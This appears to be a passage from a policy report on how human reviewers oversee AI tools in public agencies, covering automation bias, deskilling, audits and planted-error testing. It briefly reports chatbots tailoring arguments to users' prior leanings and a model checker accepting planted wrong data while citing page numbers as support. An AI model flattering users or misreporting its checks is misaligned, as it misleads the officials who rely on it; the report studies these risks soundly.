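*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without taking account of evidence against it. In an office that reviews drug safety reports, omission errors would show up as staff finding problems only in reports the software had flagged, and commission errors as signed approvals that contradict evidence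 in the same file.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three studies, which involved 605 citizens, 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants.

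This is good evidence against the idea that people defer to anything a computer produces. It is weaker evidence that officials will check a tool's work, because participants could have deferred too much to both the algorithm and the expert. Participants also made their choices in a survey, without having watched the algorithm get things right for a year. Officials would be most tempted to stop checking after that kind of experience.

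*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a randomised trial with 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, in which using AI on tasks beyond its abilities reduced the quality of their judgement by 19 percentage points. The researchers blamed overreliance. The consultants were not officials, but their work resembles a policy analyst's more closely than teachers' work does. The results first circulated in 2023, and newer models can probably do some of the tasks that the AI could not do then. But analysts still have to recognise which tasks are beyond the current model, and this is hard to tell from a fluent answer.

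The way models word their advice may add to the problem. The same 2026 paper found that language models expressed less caution about cause and effect when giving practical advice, though it tested only one family of models, in one language and a limited domain. A ministry official who asks what to do about rising hospital admissions may therefore get a more confident answer than a researcher who asks what caused them.

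### Call workers who corrected a faulty score

The best evidence that staff can resist a wrong recommendation comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect have seen a risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator. The score runs from 1 to 20 and is based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reaches 18, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

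Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the data used to calculate the score, so workers had sometimes seen scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores on workers' screens with recalculated ones, using 11,802 cases from before and after the launch.

Workers were good at spotting danger that the score had missed. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Of the families they visited in that range, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

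Workers did less well with false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of all calls the system marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. Overriding a correct flag is not necessarily an error, since a worker may know that a colleague visited the family last week. Still, the nine-point gap suggests only a modest ability to tell false alarms from real ones. If the same holds in health insurance, that is discouraging for software that flags treatments as wasteful, because the mistakes that hurt patients there are false alarms.

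These were trained officials making real decisions, so the study carries over to benefit and coverage cases better than a laboratory task does. It applies less well to guideline committees, which decide in groups and over months. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call and look up the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the score existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately because they were analysing past decisions.

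### Anchoring on a first draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or text one sees. A reviewer who disagrees with a tool's answer can change it and still end up too close to it. A nurse who would have given a client 45 hours of care might see the software's figure of 32, decide it is too low and settle on 37.

Anchoring looks like diligence because officials make many corrections, but the final number of hours is usually just above or below the tool's figure. In written work, they change adjectives and add a caveat but keep the draft's conclusion and the order of its arguments. A stronger sign of anchoring is that nobody has notes from before the draft arrived.

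Reviewers agreed more with the UK transport department's consultation tool when they saw its answers first. Seeing the answers may have influenced them, but the questions also differed.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a laboratory study, people judged a language model's answers to questions with two possible answers. The study found no evidence that people who interacted with the model were more accurate than the model alone. But they moved less towards the model's guess when it was wrong, so they had some sense of its mistakes. A few also got the model to contradict itself by questioning it in different ways, which usually lowered their confidence in its answer.

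Showing some participants arguments for both answers brought no clear overall benefit, but an exploratory analysis found that it made them more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. This suggests that an options paper drafted with a language model may anchor readers less if it argues for more than one option. Unlike the laboratory questions, however, the question of how many unnecessary operations are acceptable has no correct answer, so an anchor could shift a panel's decision without anyone being able to call the result an error.

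### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following advice when it matches one's prejudice and questioning it when it does not. In their second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background and found that participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. There was no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from a person, which suggests that people follow advice selectively whatever its source.

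The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which, according to WHO, the Dutch government's use of an algorithm led to racial profiling and unjust accusations against thousands of families. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from other citizens, or may have guessed what the study was about. If the scandal explains the result, its effect could fade as people forget it.

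Evidence from American courts is also mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones. They also cite work on Maryland, where human errors made some sentencing recommendations wrong. Judges tended to accept those that were too lenient towards violent offenders and to discount those that were too harsh. In Allegheny County, the researchers did not find that willingness to follow the score differed by race in a way that would have worsened existing disparities.

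A supervisor will seldom find selective adherence in a single file, because each decision can have a good reason, but it appears in totals across many files. If software refuses 100 similar applications from each of two towns, and reviewers overturn 12 refusals in one town and three in the other, the supervisor should ask why. A reviewer may also write long reasons when she disagrees with the tool and almost nothing when she agrees.

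Language models complicate human review because they can adjust their advice to the person asking. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people each worked through ten decision problems from economics and related fields. They first said which way they leaned. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more flattering, and others to none. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning.

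Unexpectedly, the ordinary chatbot made people's choices less polarised on average, perhaps because the arguments it raised for the other side were new to them, while those for their own side were not. This is evidence against the idea that flattering software hardens every prejudice. It is still a concern that an individual official who has decided to refuse an application can now get four well-written reasons for refusing it.

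OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, a chapter on behavioural research in public administration, lists automation bias and selective adherence as risks for civil servants who use AI. It calls for more research on how to use the tools safely, which is reasonable because much of the current evidence comes from surveys and courtrooms.

### Time pressure

A reviewer with 60 files to approve in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If a file takes 20 minutes to read properly, she can read only 21 of them. If she picks those 21 at random, she will catch at most about a third of the tool's errors. She will more likely skim all 60 and catch the errors visible on the first page.

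Time pressure is easier to detect than most other causes of weak review. Rushed reviewers spend no more time approving long files than short ones, approve faster at the end of the month, and override less often as the queue grows. Reviewers in the Scottish consultation typically spent 23 seconds on each answer, which may be enough for two sentences about lip fillers but not for a disabled person's care assessment.

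De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier studies which found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance on decision software. Much research on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where people react in seconds or minutes. A policy analyst usually has days, but she may have to read 400 pages in that time, so the pressure can be just as great.

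People also tend to adopt these tools because they are short of time. The state legislators Crowley and colleagues interviewed were interested in using AI to get information when time was limited. A legislator who uses a summary because he has no time to read the report is unlikely to check the summary against it. An agency that cuts staff after installing a tool, or installs one after cutting staff, as the FDA did, puts its reviewers in the same position.

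### Fear of blame for overriding

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the software has wrongly refused an applicant. Overriding the refusal would be better for the applicant, but approving it may be safer for the reviewer's career. If she approves a wrong refusal, she has still followed the procedure. If she overrides a correct one, the file contains her name and an explanation that her manager can criticize. She may therefore approve the software's decisions routinely even if she doesn't trust it.

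Colleagues would notice review turning into routine approval sooner than an auditor would. Staff complain to each other about the tool but still approve its output. They override it only after a manager emails them, and their notes cite the score instead of the applicant's circumstances. Overriding requires a form with three mandatory fields, while approving takes one click. When someone asks for a reason, staff say that the computer decided. Nurses in Arkansas said this too, although the state had in fact taken away their power to change the result.

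There is little direct evidence on how often fear of blame changes decisions. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory flag, but they still overrode about a third of these flags. The requirement may still have had some effect. Before the tool arrived, workers investigated 58 percent of the calls that a correct score would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71 percent. These figures don't separate the extra investigations prompted by useful information from those prompted by reluctance to ask a supervisor.

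Having to answer for a decision can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on whether staff expect questions about every bad outcome or only about their overrides. If reviewers have to explain bad outcomes even when they followed the tool, agreeing with it doesn't protect them, so they have more reason to read the file.

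### Deskilling

Deskilling removes a reviewer's ability to do the work, so giving her more time or better instructions would no longer be enough. The other mechanisms can affect a reviewer who still has that ability.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 clinical study. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The software highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

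Six points is a large fall in a few months, but the study was observational and compared different patients at different times. Changes in who came for an examination or in the doctors' workload could therefore explain some of the fall. The study also did not test whether the doctors would have recovered their skill after a few weeks without the software.

It is hard to say how far this carries over to policy work. Spotting a growth on a moving image depends on attention, and doctors practise it several times a day. Appraising a trial is slower and a reviewer can use a checklist, so policy staff might be less likely to lose the skill. But a guideline analyst may appraise only a few dozen trials a year, and a tool that takes over most of them leaves her with hardly any practice. The colonoscopy researchers could measure the decline because a laboratory can confirm what a growth is, whereas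 a ministry would have no comparable figure if its analysts became worse at spotting biased trials.

Nobody appears to have measured deskilling among health policy staff, but there are plausible warnings about it. Athni expects it at the FDA because reviewers who rely on AI for synthesis deal less directly with the primary evidence, which could weaken their ability to notice errors independently. Fourie and colleagues distinguish the loss of skill from dependency, in which an institution relies on systems it does not control. Tools may be switched on by default, under terms the supplier can change without notice, so an office can become dependent on a tool that nobody there decided to adopt. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, describes tools that can erode institutional knowledge in state and local government while adding to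 staff's administrative work.

An office can lose its skills for years before an outage or a disputed case reveals it. When the system goes down, work stops, even though the same office did that work on paper ten years earlier. Staff ask the supplier how a budget figure was calculated. Junior staff can describe what the tool produces but have never done the task themselves, and the only people who ever override the tool joined before it was introduced. As those people retire, the override rate falls, and a manager may take this as proof that the tool has improved.

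Allegheny's good results may depend on skills that will decline as workers use the tool. Its call workers had experience judging cases from the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after the score's introduction will do as well, but they cannot tell from their data, which end in December 2017.

### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

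1. Governments respond to worries about a flawed or controversial algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it.
2. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for.
3. The requirement therefore fails to prevent the harm.
4. It still reassures everyone, so agencies can adopt tools they would otherwise have had to reject, and front-line staff take the blame when something goes wrong.

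Several cases in health policy fit the premise that governments promise human oversight to make a tool respectable. CMS and the FDA both point to human reviewers when describing WISeR and Elsa, but neither has published a figure for how many errors those reviewers catch. Governments can also do this by other means, as Arkansas did when it defended its home-care algorithm as objective. If the state had promised review by nurses with real authority to change the hours, some clients would have kept their care.

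Allegheny is the obvious challenge to the claim that people cannot provide oversight. Workers there caught many dangerous cases that the faulty score had rated too low, and De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude, contrary to Green, that staff with autonomy can protect the public from a tool's mistakes. The Texas physicians who reversed first-stage refusals may be another exception, but no one has published evidence on whether their decisions were right.

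These cases weaken Green's premise but don't refute it. Allegheny's workers had the original records, time to consult them and years of practice, yet they overrode fewer than half of the wrong mandatory flags. A law that only requires a human in the loop guarantees none of those conditions. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers often call for human oversight without saying who reviews the output, what evidence they see or whether they may overrule it. Most of the safeguards in those studies were also supported by argument, with little measurement. The premise is therefore too strong as a claim about people, but it is roughly accurate for many of the rules.

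Human review can give false reassurance even when reviewers are fairly good. Suppose an agency is considering a tool that gets 300 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and its reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors and wrongly overturn 2 percent of the right answers. The final decisions would contain 134 errors, 120 from the tool and 14 introduced by the reviewers. A tool that made 50 errors would do much less damage, even with no review. If the agency accepted the worse tool because it was promised human review, that promise led to a worse result, even though the reviewers corrected 180 mistakes.

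Green wants agencies to show that a tool is suitable, and that people can actually oversee it, before they adopt it. Critics could reply that agencies will use these tools anyway, and that dropping the requirement for human review would remove the people who corrected those 180. That is a sound objection to abolishing review, but Green does not propose full automation. De-Arteaga and colleagues could accept his proposal, since their evidence comes from a county that admitted its score was faulty and let outsiders study what its staff had done about it.

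## Designing human review and checking that it works

To meet Ben Green's condition, an agency needs a review point where a person can change the outcome, and a way to measure how often that person changes it correctly. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that covers training, workload, overrides and audits. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office gives similar advice in *Human review*.

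Neither list reports a test of whether its measures work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research that does test such measures uses artificial checking tasks, so an agency has to measure how well its own reviewers perform. Review also cannot make up for a bad tool, and the EDPS advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm.

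### A review point that can change the outcome

Suppose software proposes weekly hours of home care, and a nurse reviews each proposal before the agency writes to the client. The agency could organise her review like this:

1. Managers write down the question she must answer, such as "Do these hours cover the needs in the assessment?", and state that she may change the number.
2. She gets the original assessment as well as the software's answer.
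3. If a mistake could do serious harm, she records her own figure before she sees the software's.
4. Managers limit the number of files per shift.
5. Changing a proposal takes no more effort than approving it, and nobody penalises her for an honest override.
6. She records a reason either way, and a colleague who disagrees records that too.

Writing a specific question for the reviewer to answer takes an afternoon. No experiment appears to have tested the effect of such a question on its own, but a nurse told only to "review" a file may just check that the form is complete. She should also be able to answer "cannot tell". In the studies reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly ended people's willingness to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy helped only a little. Offering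 the option is therefore not enough. Managers have to treat "cannot tell" as a normal result and have the file passed to a colleague, even though the client then waits longer.

The evidence for giving reviewers the sources is better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which some of the model's answers were wrong. The table shows how often people reached the right answer when the model was wrong.

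| What came with the wrong answer | People who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Sources and an explanation | 23.1% |
| Neither | 21.8% |
| An explanation only | 17.2% |

The nurse should therefore see the assessment before any fluent justification of the software's figure. Providing sources doesn't solve the problem, because about two-thirds of people who had them still made mistakes, and reading them takes time. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking was easier than doing the task. A link to the line about the client's meals might make checking easy enough, but a page of reasoning probably would not.

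### Recording a first view

Experiments on making people think before they accept AI advice give mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions, measures such as making people commit to a judgement first reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three measures of this general type failed.

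Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a language model's opinion either before or after giving their own. The doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first added 57 seconds to a case of about 11 minutes, or 92 seconds among doctors who followed the instructions.

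This is weaker evidence against recording a first view than it seems. The model alone scored at least 87 percent, compared with 75 percent for doctors using conventional resources, so moving towards its answer usually helped. Recording a first view is meant to help when the tool is wrong, which the trial did not test separately. Everett and colleagues also noticed that the model's supposedly independent analysis seemed to follow the doctors' answers, which had been pasted in with the case. The agency should therefore keep the nurse's figure out of the software until the software has produced its own.

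This step could take the nurse much more than an extra minute, because working out the hours herself may be most of the work. It makes sense to reserve it for large cuts in care or for a guideline panel's ratings of certainty.

A lighter measure is to ask reviewers about the tool's assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first set out its plan. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI without adding mental effort. People thought "what if" questions were more helpful, but those worked less well, and asking both kinds brought no clear benefit. An agency should therefore not choose its questions by asking staff which ones they find helpful.

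Warnings take even less effort to introduce. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments on an invented diagnostic task and concludes that warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased system's errors. Warnings may work less well once a reviewer has gone through hundreds of files. The FDA already shows staff reminders to verify Elsa's output, but it has not published whether staff do so.

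### Time, overrides and dissent

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks after demanding decisions. The cost is mostly staff. Sixty files a day at 20 minutes each take 20 hours, so an agency with one reviewer for all of them would need two more. No experiment appears to have tested a limit on workload, but *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, shows that careful checking can work. Human review cut significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, and in simulations clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing a draft. However, omissions remained hard to spot, and clinicians who heard the conversation have an advantage over a nurse reading someone else's assessment.

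To protect reviewers' ability to override the system, the EDPS wants that power written into their job description and wants them to be able to stop the whole system without reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. Some overrides will be wrong, so the agency has to accept a few over-generous care packages. Nobody seems to have tested these protections experimentally either.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If each reason takes a minute to write, this adds nearly 17 hours to 1,000 approvals. Reviewers will soon paste in the same phrase unless the form requires a fact from the file, such as "needs help to lift a cup". There is no direct evidence that written reasons for agreement improve decisions, but they give auditors something to check.

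For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS suggests that two people review the case independently, with an agreed way to settle disagreements. If each reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, and an error missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other, together they miss 16 percent. Of 50 errors, 8 would get through instead of 20. In practice, both may miss the same subtle errors, so the gain would be smaller. The second review also doubles the work, and if each reviewer objects to 2 percent of 950 correct proposals, up to 38 of those proposals will need a third opinion.

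### Which outputs to review

| Method | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every output | A single mistake could do lasting harm, and there are few enough files to read properly | Reviewers hurry as numbers grow |
| Risk-based selection | There are many files, and staff know which are most likely to be wrong or harmful | Nobody reads the errors outside the selection |
| Random sample | Staff can reverse mistakes, or need to know the overall error rate | Most individual errors get through |

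Suppose the agency has 67 hours a month to review 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers could spend four minutes on each and catch perhaps 20 errors. Or they could spend 20 minutes on each of 200 risky files, such as large cuts for people who live alone. If those files contain 35 of the errors and reviewers catch 80 percent, they find 28, more than by reviewing every file, but the other 15 errors are in files nobody reads. Reviewing a small random sample of the unselected files would show whether the selection rule is missing a whole type of case.

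In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), researchers examined about 7,000 checks that a language model had made on 200 applications. They found that 76 percent needed no human intervention because they were correct or obviously wrong, which suggests how much review work could be saved. But to save that work, an agency would have to predict which checks need a person, whereas the researchers found out by examining them.

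Software can make that prediction badly. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory test of one model on one task, concludes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence. Its author cautions that the scores used for routing are not validated measures of confidence. Before an agency routes files by a model's confidence, it should check that the low-confidence answers are wrong more often than the high-confidence ones.

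A selection rule can also flag too much. *AI and Public Health* (PATH, 2026), a report on expert discussions that the health organisation convened with the OECD, describes clinical tools that marked every case as high-risk and overwhelmed community health workers. Reviewers of benefit files would probably start to ignore flags if they received too many. The selection must also include both approvals and refusals. The ICO notes that a recruiting manager may weigh up the successful candidate's whole profile but reject another with a click because of a low score. Similarly, an insurer that studies only its approvals would miss any refusals its reviewers made without thinking.

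### What panels add

WHO recommends that multidisciplinary panels assess an AI output's methods, relevance to policy and ethical implications. One reviewer is unlikely to spot every kind of problem. On the committee considering lung scans, a statistician might notice that the software had combined trials of very different lengths, a nurse might know that the proposed clinics close before shift workers get home, and an anthropologist might ask why one community ignores invitations from the hospital.

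A panel of eight people who each spend four hours reading and two hours in a meeting uses 48 person-hours on one question, and finding a date may take weeks. That is reasonable for a national screening programme but impossible for 1,000 home-care files. For those, single reviewers could handle the files while a panel approves the selection rule, decides which errors would matter most and studies patterns in the overrides every few months. Panel members should write down their views before the meeting so that the first speaker does not anchor everyone else. No experiment in this literature appears to compare panels with single reviewers of AI output in health policy, so the case for panels depends on the range of knowledge their members bring.

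### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure reviewers is to plant known errors and count how many they catch. The EDPS recommends doing this regularly where it would not harm staff performance or the people concerned, and recording accuracy and speed each time. The ICO suggests a similar exercise, which it calls mystery shopping. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used types of error that would also suit evidence reviews: an altered number, an invalid statistical claim, an overstated finding, and a reversed conclusion or trend. A home-care agency should also test for omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a client's need for help at night.

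Staff should know that managers plant errors, but not when. Managers keep a list of the planted files and remove them before any letter goes out. They should spread 30 errors over several months, because reviewers who find one in every third file will look harder than usual.

Tests of human review should also continue once staff have come to trust the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers. An agency that tested only its best staff in the first week would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch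 the tool's errors.

A reviewer who catches 18 of 30 planted errors has a catch rate of 60 percent, but with so few errors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 75 percent. The low end is just above the 38 percent that reviewers in the earlier example had to exceed to do more good than harm. If she catches 14 of 30 the next time, the drop could easily be chance. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 50 to 69 percent, but it could take a year to plant that many errors discreetly. Combining results across a team is quicker, though it can hide one reviewer who has stopped reading.

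A catch rate also needs a false-alarm rate beside it, since a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every error. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends signal detection theory, which separates the ability to recognise errors from the readiness to object. If *H* is the share of errors caught, *F* is the share of correct outputs wrongly questioned, and *z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve, then:

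- sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct outputs, is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*);
- the threshold for objecting is *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2, where a higher figure means the reviewer needs more evidence.

| | Reviewer who objects rarely | Reviewer who objects readily |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 60% | 80% |
| Correct outputs wrongly questioned | 2% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 2.3 | 1.9 |
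| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wrong outcomes per 1,000 files, if the tool gets 50 wrong | 39 | About 153 |

The reviewer with the higher catch rate is worse at telling errors from correct outputs, and she leaves almost four times as many wrong outcomes as the other reviewer. Training in what errors look like might improve her judgement, but telling her to be more vigilant would probably just lower her threshold for calling something an error even further.

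Planted errors can test software checkers too. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a review's data and asked a model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed 40 cells with swapped entries, citing page numbers as if the data were there. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), none of the model review setups tested caught more than half of the factual errors or more than 18 percent of the contextual ones.

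*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports that fixed rules caught all 27 planted defects, while a general language model caught 11. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a third of the defects concerned style and the project tested its own checks. Fixed rules are still a sensible choice for checking sums and references, and they leave reviewers more time to consider meaning.

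### Auditing a random sample

Planted errors show how well reviewers catch known mistakes. To audit how many real mistakes they miss, a second person re-examines a random sample of finished files without having seen the reviewer's decisions. The sample should include files where the reviewer agreed with the tool, because those would reveal routine approval.

If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 2 percent and 149 outputs, that is 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 95 percent. Rarer errors need larger samples:

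| Share of outputs that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

If auditors find no errors in 149 files, the agency can be fairly confident that fewer than 2 percent are wrong, provided the auditors catch every error in the files they check. If they catch only 60 percent of errors, they would need to find none in 249 files to give the same confidence. Checking 149 files at 20 minutes each takes about 50 hours.

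The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10 percent of decision logs, but a fixed percentage suits few agencies. Ten percent of 300 decisions is 30, and if six of the 300 are wrong, the sample has only a 47 percent chance of including any of them. Ten percent of 20,000 is 2,000, far more than an agency needs to find an error at the same rate. An agency would do better to choose the smallest error rate that would worry it and calculate the sample size from that. The ICO advises agencies to write down the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance.

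### What an override rate can show

Neither an override rate nor a fall in that rate shows whether reviewers are making the right changes. Managers probably like the figure because it is the easiest to collect. If two teams each review 1,000 proposals and override 50, both have an override rate of 5 percent, even if one team corrects 50 real errors while the other corrects 10 and changes 40 proposals that were already correct.

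*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study in which people made predictions with advice from several AI systems, used more informative measures, including how often people kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong and how often they were right in the end after first disagreeing with it. If a nurse's first figure was right and the software's was wrong in 40 audited files, and she kept hers in 28 of them, she resisted bad advice 70 percent of the time. An agency can calculate this rate only if it recorded her first figure and later established the right one.

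Override rates still help managers decide where to look. A sudden fall, or a large gap between two offices with similar clients, is a good reason to check case files. Setting a target for overrides would make the rate unreliable, because reviewers would change a few harmless proposals each week to meet it.

### Retesting after the tool changes

An agency has to repeat its tests when it changes the model's instructions or the documents the model searches, and when the supplier updates the model. The agency may not know about the supplier's updates, according to *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The contract should require notice of changes, and staff should run a fixed set of test cases every week in case the supplier doesn't give notice.

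Language models can also give different answers without any update, so *Beyond accuracy* recommends comparing the differences between versions with the differences between repeat runs of an unchanged version over the same period. Suppose staff run the old version twice on 200 cases and 6 answers differ. If the new version's answers differ from the old one's in 8 cases, that is little more than ordinary variation, but 40 would show that something has changed. Staff should read the altered answers either way, since any one of them might cut off somebody's care. The EDPS adds that an update can make reviewers' training out of date. Nurses who have learned that the tool overlooks diabetes need to know if it now overlooks something else, so managers should plant a new set of errors after a major change.

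Performance can also drift while the software stays the same. A model that predicts hospital admissions becomes less accurate as the population ages. Kellogg and colleagues argue that language models need different monitoring because they aren't trained for one task in one population, and suggest pooling errors from tasks that use the same ability. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to write three kinds of summary. Each kind occasionally omits information, and the hospital has to combine the errors from all three to see that omissions occur when the input is too long. A ministry could pool omissions from consultation summaries, appeal files and committee papers in the same way, but it would need a central team, and departments would have to describe errors consistently.

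### Working without the tool

Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI, partly so that the organisation can still switch off a failing tool. The EDPS also recommends testing staff without the system.

If a home-care file takes 40 minutes by hand and 20 minutes with the tool, doing one in every 20 files by hand adds about 17 hours of work per 1,000 files. No study of policy staff shows how much practice is enough. The Polish colonoscopy study measured a fall in unaided performance but did not test a remedy. The files done by hand also allow a useful comparison, because staff can run the tool on them afterwards and see where the answers differ. Staff who joined after the tool was introduced should take part too.

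### Incident logs and stopping rules

An incident log records mistakes that affect someone and near misses that staff catch late. Each entry needs the date, the version of the tool, the input, the output, what the reviewer saw, the effect on the person and the correction. Staff then search for other cases with the same fault, which Arkansas officials were slow to do after they learned of the cerebral palsy mistake. The EDPS wants failures to lead to an investigation of causes rather than a search for a scapegoat. Reviewers who expected to be blamed would have good reason to leave their own mistakes out of the log.

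The agency should agree before launch what will make it stop, because a manager who has just announced large savings will find reasons to continue. For home care, the rules might be:

- Pause all automated cuts if an error that review missed leaves one client without essential help.
- Pause the tool if an audit of 149 files finds seven or more errors.
- Return to manual decisions if reviewers' catch rate falls below the level at which review does more good than harm.
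- Keep a new version out of use until staff have retested it.

The limit of seven is based on the agency tolerating errors in 2 percent of files. At that rate, an audit would find about three errors on average, and about 3 percent of audits would find seven or more. If the rate rose to 6 percent, about 80 percent of audits would reach the limit. Twelve monthly audits would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the first response could be a short pause while staff examine the errors.

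Stopping the tool is realistic only if people can take over. The ICO suggests agreeing how long a fallback should run while developers fix the fault, and allowing a mixed arrangement in which software processes the files first and people check them. If the agency receives 1,000 files a month and its staff can decide only 600 by hand in the 400 hours they have, it has to settle in advance what happens to the other 400 files. For example, people renewing could keep their existing hours of care while staff deal first with new applicants who have none.

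The manual forms and guidance also have to match current policy, and staff need access to the records when the software is off. Working without the tool for one day a quarter would test this and give staff some of the practice they need anyway. If staff cannot get through that day's urgent files, the agency should find out why before a real shutdown.

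## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

Someone must have the power to pause a tool or limit a reviewer's workload, and the duty to explain why they did or did not use it. When an agency uses a language model, the supplier and the agency's data team, reviewers and senior officials share control over the results. After a mistake, each can often say truthfully that someone else could have prevented it.

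### How responsibility scatters

Chaturvedi and colleagues divide those involved into four groups. Providers train the model and decide when to release it, integrators connect it to documents and write its standing instructions, deployers decide what staff may use it for, and overseers check the results.

Suppose a health technology assessment (HTA) agency is appraising a new lung cancer drug, and a language model drafts the summary of side effects. In the trial report, 14 percent of patients had serious liver damage, but the draft gives 4 percent. The provider had updated the model a week earlier. The integrator's search function had retrieved a table from an interim analysis, and the data team had tested the tool only on shorter reports. The reviewer had 20 minutes to check 400 pages. The committee relied on the summary, and the minister accepted the committee's recommendation. Most of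 these choices were defensible, but together they led to a recommendation based on a wrong number, an example of what political theorists call the problem of many hands.

WHO warns that grievances are difficult to address after harm when it is unclear whether developers, policymakers or implementers are liable. A contract can settle which organisation pays for a mistake, but a patient group usually has no contract with the supplier and cannot require it to explain what went wrong.

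Agencies often offer documentation instead of saying who is responsible. Chaturvedi and colleagues call documentation the cheapest safeguard and the easiest to mistake for accountability. They also note that an AI governance committee can exist and meet without any record that it has changed a decision about a tool. An outsider could check by asking when the committee last rejected or delayed a tool.

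### The moral crumple zone

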